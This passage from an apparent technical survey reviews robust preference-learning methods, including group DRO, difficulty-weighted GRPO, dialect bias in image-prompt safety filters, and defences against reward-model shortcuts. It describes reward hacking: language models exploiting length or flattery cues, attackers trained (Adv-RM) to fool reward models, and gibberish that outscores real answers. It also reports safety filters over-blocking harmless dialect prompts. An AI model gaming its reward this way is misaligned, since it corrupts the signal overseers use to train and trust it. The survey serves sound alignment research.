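min over θ of max over g of { average DPO loss on the preferences of group g }

The training procedure resembles group DRO's but, as *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) summarises it, corrects for group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged. The measure of success is the loss on the worst-served group.

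This objective protects people with minority preferences, which is a different aim from removing a shortcut. It would weaken a shortcut only if the shortcut were less reliable in some groups than in others. If every group prefers longer answers to the same degree, length is an equally useful cue however the groups are weighted.

### When an adversary infers the groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, do without group labels. They work with the older form of preference training, in which a reward model scores the language model's answers and reinforcement learning raises the scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. They argue that this process favours easy prompts with quick rewards and neglects hard ones. Their method alternates between two steps:

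1. A small classifier sorts the answers into two groups so as to make the groups' average rewards differ as much as possible.
2. The language model trains to raise the average reward while reducing the difference between the groups.

The second step maximises:

average reward − β × variance of the group averages

Unlike group DRO, this objective penalises differences between groups' average rewards. Suppose two equally large groups have average rewards of 2 and 4. With β = 1, the objective is the mean minus the variance, or 3 − 1 = 2. Raising the worse group's average to 3 increases the objective to 3.25, but lowering the better group's average to 3 also increases it to 2.25. The objective can therefore improve when one group does worse and the other does no better, which never happens with group DRO.

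The method also adapts the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is stronger for answers that probably belong to the better group, so the model can explore more freely on hard prompts.

Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained with a fixed penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won and lost; the rest were ties.

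| Prompts | Full method | Without the group term | Without the adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4 / 25.9 | 31.1 / 30.1 | 35.2 / 28.5 |
| Requests for help | 29.5 / 6.7 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 |
| Summaries | 34.1 / 17.7 | 29.3 / 24.4 | 31.3 / 22.9 |

The group term accounts for most of the advantage, and human judges gave similar verdicts on the full method. Against DPO, the method clearly won more often on requests for help but roughly tied on harmful requests (29.6% wins and 29.5% losses). It also did well on prompts from other sources. However, win rates measure general quality, so they don't show whether the model relies less on shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues report that their model's rewards are spread more evenly than PPO's and take this as a sign that it does, but this evidence is indirect.

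### When the worst case is a reward model

Fisch and colleagues did test a known shortcut, the length of an answer. In their method, the worst case is the least favourable reward model in a set of plausible ones:

max over language models of min over reward models of { average reward of the new answers − average reward of the starting model's answers − β × distance from the starting model }

The choice of which reward models to include in the set matters, as the choice of set does in other forms of distributionally robust optimisation. A small set may contain no good reward model. If the set is very large, almost any change to the language model will lower its score under at least one reward model, so training barely changes it.

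In practice, training uses a simpler loss. For each batch, the algorithm picks the reward model closest to the language model's implied preferences and trains the language model to match it more closely. An added penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the method cautious, even though picking the closest reward model seems optimistic.

The test task was to summarise Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues first trained a reward model on human judgements and treated its scores as the truth, so they could measure success exactly. They then selected training sets of 30,000 summary pairs in which the longer one won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. From each set they drew five smaller ones with different length biases and trained a reward model on each.

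When the longer summary won in half of the training pairs or fewer, the set of five reward models generally gave the best results, clearly ahead of DPO. When it won in more than 60% of pairs, matching a single reward model worked best. The difference makes sense because the "true" scores lean towards longer summaries, so training data that favour short ones are more misleading than data that exaggerate the preference for long ones.

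The gain seems to come from reward models that disagree about length. When the training data favoured short summaries, the best-matching reward model often had the opposite bias. A set of checkpoints from one reward model's training brought no benefit. Someone therefore has to suspect a shortcut before building the set, much as someone has to label the groups for group DRO. Without a planted bias, the method did about as well as DPO, winning 49.7% of comparisons and losing 46.9% on a dataset of helpful answers.

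These reward models stay fixed while the language model trains. Making the reward models themselves more robust, for example by training them against an adversary, is a separate line of work.

### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

The abbreviation GRPO can mean Group Robust Preference Optimization, but it usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm for training models to reason. In the second algorithm, a "group" is several answers to the same prompt and is unrelated to a worst-served group of examples.

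For each maths problem, the algorithm has the model write several answers, which a program marks as right (1) or wrong (0). It then compares each answer with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward for this prompt) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model.

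Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add a worst-group objective to this algorithm. Ordinary training samples all prompts equally, so it spends much of its effort on problems the model can already solve. Their groups are bins of prompts with similar difficulty, and prompts change bins as the model improves. The prompt-weighting method, Prompt-GDRO, works like this:

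1. For each prompt, record how often recent sets of eight answers contained at least one correct answer. Use this rate to put the prompt in a bin: below 10%, 10–20%, and so on. A prompt has to cross a boundary by some margin before it changes bins, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.
2. Compute the average loss in each bin and update a running average S_b.
3. Give each bin a weight of exp(η × S_b), up to a cap, where η sets how sharply the weights favour high losses.
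4. Multiply the advantages of each answer by its bin's weight, and update the model.

Using the average loss rather than the total prevents a bin from gaining weight merely because it contains many prompts.

The weights behave differently from those in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, where a group that keeps the highest loss eventually takes nearly all the weight. With η = 1 and steady losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2, Prompt-GDRO settles at relative weights of 22%, 22% and 55%. In effect, it minimises a softened version of the highest loss:

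(1/η) × log Σ exp(η × L_b)

With B bins, this is never lower than the highest loss and exceeds it by at most log(B) / η. A larger η brings it closer to the original objective.

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 maths problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers is right, with relative improvements in brackets.

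| Parameters | Ordinary GRPO | Prompt weighting | Answer allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 (+9.7%) | 56.1 (+10.6%) |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 (+13.1%) | 62.3 (+10.6%) |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 (+9.0%) | 67.8 (+9.2%) |

In absolute terms, prompt weighting gained 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 points. Single-answer accuracy also rose, from 50.6% to 63.2% for the smallest model on MATH 500, but by only 1.5 to 1.7 points at each model size on the much harder AIME competition problems. All of these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may somewhat overstate every method's performance.

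The last column shows a second method, Rollout-GDRO, which keeps the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes for each prompt. The average stays at four, so total compute does not rise. In theory, the number of answers per prompt should be proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's training signal. For example, two equally large bins with variances of 1 and 9 should get two and six answers per prompt. The variance of the combined signal is then 20% lower than with four answers each. Panaganti and colleagues have not yet tried the two methods together.

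A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark measured the worst group directly. Single-answer accuracy in that group was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on fixed classes of problems, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. With fixed classes, the weight collapsed onto about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept it spread across about 24.

The "worst" groups here are the problems that the model can solve occasionally, rather than the hardest ones. A larger weight does nothing for a prompt whose answers are all wrong, because it multiplies advantages of zero. During training, the weight moved to the bins where 60–90% of recent sets of eight answers contained a correct one. If the answers are independent, each answer in those bins is right about 11–25% of the time. Allocating more answers to a prompt can extend training to somewhat harder problems. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right,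 a set of four contains a right one 19% of the time and a set of twelve 46% of the time.

These gains are on hard problems, and the benchmarks do not test whether a model relies on a shortcut. A problem on which a shortcut fails may land in the same bin as one that simply takes more steps. Prompt-GDRO could still weaken a shortcut, as Just Train Twice does, if the failures land in bins with a high weight. But the grading program checks only the final answer, so a shortcut that gives the right number gets the full reward. One could test whether Prompt-GDRO weakens shortcuts by adding a cue to the training problems, such as a phrase that tends to appear with a certain answer, and removing the correlation in the test problems.

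### Social bias and dialects

Two other studies from 2026 apply group DRO to real-world harms, but both use small BERT-family models. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) fine-tuned four such models to fill in missing words in sentences about gender, race and religion. Ordinary fine-tuning can strengthen stereotypes, such as a preference for "his" over "her" in a sentence about a doctor.

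The RobustDebias method infers six groups from the model's representations of the sentences. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, and gives extra weight to sentences about less common demographics. Within each group, it averages only the highest losses, then trains the model on the group with the highest average.

One of the tests, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical word to an anti-stereotypical one, so the ideal score is 50%. The third method in the table infers groups in the same way but doesn't use the demographics.

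| Model | ERM | Group DRO by demographic | Inferred groups | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 55.9 |

RobustDebias came closest to 50% for every model and left general language ability about the same or slightly better. Most of the improvement comes from the inferred groups and the focus on high losses, since the demographic information adds only 0.3 to 1.1 points. It is hard to tell whether that small gain is more than noise, because the paper describes a single fine-tuning run in its main text but an average over five seeds in its appendix. On CrowS-Pairs, another test of stereotypes, the version without demographic information scored closer to 50% on race for BERT (54.2% against 56.7%).

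Plain group DRO helped RoBERTa considerably but not BERT. One possible reason is that its groups do not separate sentences that fit a gender stereotype from those that contradict it.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that block harmful requests to image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects: African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. One filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Typos that shifted the prompts' embeddings by a similar amount barely changed the rate, which suggests the filter was reacting to features of the dialect, not just to unusual text.

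To find a remedy, Kim and colleagues trained a DistilBERT filter on data with very few dialect prompts. Each of the twelve groups paired one of the six varieties of English with the label "harmful" or "harmless". Group DRO both draws all groups equally often and minimises the worst-group loss, so they added a version with balanced batches and the ordinary average loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy (in %), averaged over ten runs.

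| Standard English in training data | ERM | Balanced batches | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.12 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
| 99.0% | 99.54 | 99.65 | 99.92 |
| 99.5% | 84.58 | 90.79 | 91.50 |

In the last row, balanced batches gained 6.2 points and the worst-group loss added only 0.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on the dialects more often. That would fit the earlier finding that balancing does about as well as group DRO on most benchmarks. However, the standard deviations in this row are between 17 and 20 points, so with ten runs per method, even the gain from balanced batches is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points.

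The results probably vary so much because there is so little dialect data. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 0.5% is about 21 dialect prompts, or about two for each combination of dialect and label. With twice as many, ordinary training already scored above 99%. The task may also be too easy to show differences between the methods. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky requests and the harmless ones from photo captions, so a filter could do well by telling the two sources apart, which would itself be a shortcut.

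## Does adversarial training stop preference learning from rewarding shortcuts?

Adversarial training makes a reward model more reliable on strange or altered responses, and a language model trained on its scores can improve for longer before it starts to exploit them. There is much less evidence that it removes ordinary shortcuts such as length or flattery. Other methods target those shortcuts directly and can reduce them a lot, but this has mostly been shown in experiments where the researchers knew about the shortcut or had planted it.

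### How a reward model learns a shortcut

A reward model r learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The usual loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Rewarding any feature that preferred responses tend to have can lower this loss, whatever people's reasons were for preferring them. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons and the model's only input is which response is longer. If w is the bonus for being longer, the loss is lowest when σ(w) = 0.7, which gives w = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Using a million comparisons from the same source instead of a thousand would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but wouldn't remove the bonus.

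Real reward models also receive features of quality as input, but they can still learn to rely on spurious ones. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways in which a spurious feature can gain weight. It can predict the preferred response directly, or it can correlate with core features that predict it. Both depend only on the data distribution, so collecting more data from the same distribution does not remove the reliance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, also argue that more data cannot fix such biases.

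A reward model can even learn to reward something that the annotators dislike. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts containing "can you". About half of the training responses were good and used the word "AI", while the other half were worse and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%. The rankings did not record why a response was better, so a reward model trained on them could learn to reward the word itself. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

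Training a language model on these scores makes the problem worse. If padding raises the score as much as correcting an error does, and is easier to produce, training will favour padding. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Part of that rise came from the starting model, which they had built to link the word with quality. With ordinary starting models and the same preference data, the share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in another.

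### Adv-RM: training an attacker on purpose

A language model that exploits its reward model is already a kind of adversary. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train one deliberately and use what it finds to repair the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, has six steps:

1. Take the reward model under attack, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂, and put their scores on the same scale.
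2. Have an attacker, which starts as an ordinary language model, write responses. If R₁ scores a response above the ordinary model's average for that prompt, the attacker earns R₁ − λR₂. Otherwise, it earns less than any response that passes this threshold.
3. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning to earn more.
4. Keep the responses that pass the threshold and on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
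5. Pair each of them with a better-than-average response from the ordinary model, and label the ordinary response as preferred.
6. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one.

The constant λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker was rewarded mainly for responses with low R₂ scores. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 on R₁ and 2 on R₂ gets −17. In a test with artificial preferences, attacks succeeded 93% of the time with the full method, 16% when both reward models had equal weight, and 0% without the threshold.

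Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rates (in %) were:

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
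| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human judges found that an older attack, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded only 13–20% of the time. The 24% figure is concerning because step 5 labels every attack as the worse response without asking a person. The researchers suggest that AI judges may be fooled too. The human ratings support this, but they cover only about 50 pairs per method.

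Each reward model had its own weakness, and attacks on one model rarely worked on another. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest Nemotron to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues first treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. The language model trained with Adv-RM peaked at only a slightly higher true score, but it kept most of that score as training continued, and its responses grew only slightly longer. With real preference data, the language model kept improving over its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reward model holds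 up when a language model is trained against it.

Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary preference training. After the second round the attack no longer worked. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made results worse, perhaps because the attacks are too similar.

Training several reward models and lowering the score whenever they disagree takes less compute than adversarial training, but the penalty mostly adds noise to ordinary training. Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the true score was −0.70 for the attacker's responses and −0.05 for ordinary ones.

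### Training against edits and insertions

Adv-RM searches for any text that one particular reward model scores wrongly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) instead train against several known types of attack at once. They study reward models together with the models that search engines use to find and rank passages, since both score text. This makes failure easy to define. A reward model fails if an edited version of a rejected response outscores the preferred one, or if adding an unrelated sentence raises a response's score.

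Their combined method uses four kinds of change:

- **Simple edits:** delete, duplicate or swap characters or words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps:** replace a token (a word or part of one) with one that the gradient suggests will raise the score.
- **Insertions:** add an unrelated sentence.
- **Embedding perturbations:** shift the token embeddings, as FreeLB does.

For the first three, the training loss includes a penalty whenever the altered text scores higher than the original:

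penalty = weight × max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

The attacks in the test were much stronger than those in training, with up to 512 rounds of edits and 256 candidates per round. The table shows how often they succeeded (in %) against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the model's average accuracy on ordinary preference benchmarks. Training did not include "plausible swaps", which are replacements suggested by a language model.

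| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Insertions | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Embedding perturbations only | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Insertions only | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

The combined training greatly reduced the success of attacks using the two kinds of edit it included, but barely reduced the success of attacks using plausible swaps. It did make plausible-swap attacks harder, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83. Embedding perturbations alone had little effect, which fits the earlier finding that they give film-review classifiers little protection against real changes in wording.

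Tamber and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of ordinary and hardened reward models. The language model drifted less from its starting point when trained with the hardened reward models. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the responses from hardened training in about 46% of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 39–43%, and the rest were ties. The advantage is statistically significant but modest.

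Stronger adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences, but the language model trained on it did just as well. This suggests that robustness helped, not just a generally better reward model. Less drift is weaker evidence, because a language model can also drift less when its scores are harder to raise. The comparison also does not separate quality from length, so the judge may have shared some of the reward model's biases.

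### Gibberish can still score highly

Adv-RM's attacker starts from ordinary language and tends to stay close to it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its attacker writes a response, and a fixed rule turns the response into nonsense by replacing each token with another. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker on that score alone. The method needs neither access to the reward model's parameters nor a second reward model.

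The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. With one replacement rule, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% of the time. With another, it averaged 43.8 and scored higher in all 800 cases. For one prompt, which requested a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the gibberish consisted of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

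Only some nonsense works. Random strings of tokens scored −3.4 on average and never beat GPT-5, and the second rule succeeded only 1.1% of the time before the attacker had trained. The effect can also depend oddly on length. Under the first rule, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048-token responses averaged more than 30.

Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a search through readable text leaves much of the input space unexplored. It does not show that Adv-RM fails, because they did not attack an adversarially trained reward model. Ordinary preference training may be unlikely to reach such gibberish, because it starts from fluent text and penalises moving away from it, whereas the attack had no such penalty.

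### Does this robustness extend to length and flattery?

Unlike text without punctuation, long or flattering responses are common in the training data, and many of them are good. Labelling a garbled response as worse doesn't train the reward model to compare two fluent responses of different lengths.

Adv-RM's attacker may even avoid shortcuts that both reward models share. If both favour long responses, length raises R₂ as well as R₁, and with λ = 10 the penalty far outweighs the gain. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors that all the reward models share. It is therefore surprising that length grew little in their artificial test. Perhaps some of the attacks were long as well as bad, and so also served as counterexamples to the length shortcut.

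Training on insertions is the closest to a direct defence against padding, because it requires that a longer version of the same response not score higher. But the ordinary reward model already raised its score for an unrelated sentence only 2.3% of the time. If it favours length, it probably does so by rewarding text that looks relevant, such as a repeated point or an unnecessary caveat, which these insertions do not cover.

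Robustness does not transfer reliably even between artificial attacks. In Tamber and colleagues' reward models, training on insertions also gave some protection against edits, but training with stronger embedding perturbations did not improve robustness to insertions. There is therefore little reason to assume that robustness to these attacks would carry over to flattery.

### Why ties work

Other methods add comparisons in which the shortcut does not help. RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, reuses responses to other prompts as irrelevant answers. It labels a relevant response as better than an irrelevant one, regardless of length, and labels two irrelevant responses as tied. The tied responses can differ in length and style, but those differences do not predict the label.

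Tie training makes the contrast more precise by pairing two equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. Each of them counts as the winner half the time. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss is:

loss on a tie = −½ × [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − ½, which is zero only when m = 0. In the example where being longer adds 0.85 to the reward, the reward model gives the longer response a 70% chance of winning. The target for a tie is 50%, so the slope is 0.2 and training lowers the length bonus. Once the bonus is zero, the tie has no further effect. Because the two responses have the same core features, a tie does not directly change the weights of those features.

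Adding ties shrinks the bonus but doesn't eliminate it, because the original data still favours longer responses. With as many ties as ordinary comparisons, the longer response wins 60% of the time overall and the best bonus falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With four times as many ties, it falls to 0.16. Adding any number of ordinary comparisons from the same source instead would leave it at 0.85.

Ties also avoid a problem with counterfactual data, which is that it can teach a model to ignore the core features the editor left unchanged. However, ties require someone who knows the shortcut and can change it without changing the quality of the response.

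Training on a large pool of ties takes a lot of computation, and many of them have little effect because the model is already indifferent between the two responses. In October 2026, Moya and colleagues therefore proposed choosing ties in four steps:

1. Train a model on the original preferences alone.
2. Compute m for every candidate tie, which only requires running the model.
3. Keep the ties with the largest differences in either direction.
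4. Train a new model on the original preferences and the chosen ties.

They also derived how much a single tie changes the reliance on spurious features in a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of features. The change depends on the size of m and on the direction in which the tie pushes the weights once the other weights have adjusted, so a tie can occasionally increase the reliance. Choosing ties by the size of m ignores direction, but if the differences between responses follow a suitable normal distribution, it gives the best expected result of any rule based on m alone.

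The method also worked in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were associated with the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In another task, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Moya and colleagues could make these ties almost perfectly by replacing details or deleting emojis. Removing flattery from real responses without changing anything else would be much harder.

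### Penalising the shortcut directly

If a shortcut can be measured, training can also penalise the reward model for following it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, counts characters to measure length and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) from 0 to 10. The loss is:

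−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ × Σ (correlation of the reward with each shortcut)²

K measures how similar the two responses are in length, flattery and other features. The more similar they are, the larger the score difference the model has to produce, so it learns more from pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain. However, λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so K changes any pair's influence by at most about 10%. The penalty on correlations may therefore matter more. Strangely, the measured features also include helpfulness, which a reward model's scores should reflect.

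Style still misled PRISM on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between responses, even though PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, unlike those of an ordinary reward model. PRISM was right in 90.6% of the easy comparisons, in which the better response has the more elaborate style, but in only 46.9% of the hard ones, in which the worse response does. An ordinary Skywork model of the same size scored 89.0% and 46.6%. Formatting, which is not among the features that Ye and colleagues list, may partly explain why PRISM did worse on the hard comparisons. A shortcut can also sway comparisons between responses to the same prompt while having no correlation with the scores across all prompts.

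Wang and colleagues use a stricter condition in their causal reward model (CRM). They sort responses into bins, for example by length, and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. This can penalise too much if longer responses really are better, so a conditional version compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

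A test of the method on flattery used training pairs with "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected one in the rest. When 50 responses were sampled for each test prompt, the language model used the phrase in all 50 for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the basic CRM and 19.8% with the conditional CRM. This is a large improvement, but the measure is generous because it would not count a prompt with the phrase in 49 of its 50 responses.

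The conditional version did worse in some other tests. In one, the task was to classify IMDB film reviews, and the training data linked a topic such as music with positive reviews. Average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic was 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the basic CRM and 58% with the conditional one. On Yelp reviews, both versions of CRM scored above 97%. Which version works better depends on the data, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

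Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, change the representation instead. Their method, CARD, encodes each text as two sets of variables. A penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that Obliviator uses, makes one set independent of the known shortcut, and the reward model sees only that set. They tested it on planted flattery and on shoe reviews in which colour went with praise and size with criticism, varying how often the shortcut held in the test data. The worst accuracies (in %) were:

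| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| CRM | 54 | 34 |
| CARD | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

CARD did best, but its scores are still low. Its gain on the shoe reviews may not come mainly from separating the variables. A reward model that was given both sets of variables scored 55%, so most of the improvement over 31% came from the new encoding as a whole. Separating the variables did reduce a direct measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. These models use a small BERT encoder, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a large reward model.

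### Which methods have researchers compared?

Each of these studies compares only a few methods, usually on its own test:

| Methods | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, RRM, groups of reward models | How long the language model keeps improving | Adv-RM lasted longest; RRM was a strong rival |
| RRM, InfoRM, WARM | Planted word "AI" | RRM and InfoRM slowed its spread but lost quality; WARM did not stop it |
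| PRISM, RRM, ODIN | Quality and length of responses | PRISM won more often, with responses of moderate length |
| CARD, CRM | Planted flattery and topics | CARD was more accurate |
| Selected ties, random ties | Planted hotel details and emojis | Selected ties worked better |

(InfoRM limits how much information the reward model can keep about a response, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and ODIN separates length from quality in the last layer.)

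None of these studies compares ties, PRISM, CRM or CARD with Adv-RM or with Tamber and colleagues' combined training. Three of the comparisons include RRM, but each measures something different. The methods are not mutually exclusive, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest using Adv-RM with RRM.

The test with the word "AI" is the hardest for RRM. Under reinforcement learning, the share of responses with the word rose to at most 67% with RRM and 59% with InfoRM, compared with 100% for WARM. But quality also improved less with RRM and InfoRM. Responses beat the starting model's about 70% of the time with RRM and 64% with InfoRM, compared with over 90% for WARM (50% would mean no change). Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model led to a similar tradeoff. By the fifth round, the word spread much less, but quality also rose more slowly.

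A better reward model may not be enough in such cases. Hahm and colleagues also used four independent reward models that gave slightly higher scores to responses without "AI" when the content was similar. When they used these models to pick the best of several responses from the biased language model, the word still became more common as the number of candidates grew, because the good responses usually contained it. The scores reflected quality accurately, so correcting them would not have helped. The language model first has to produce equally good responses without the word. When Hahm and colleagues trained a version whose responses were about equally good with and without "AI", picking the best one no longer made the word more common.
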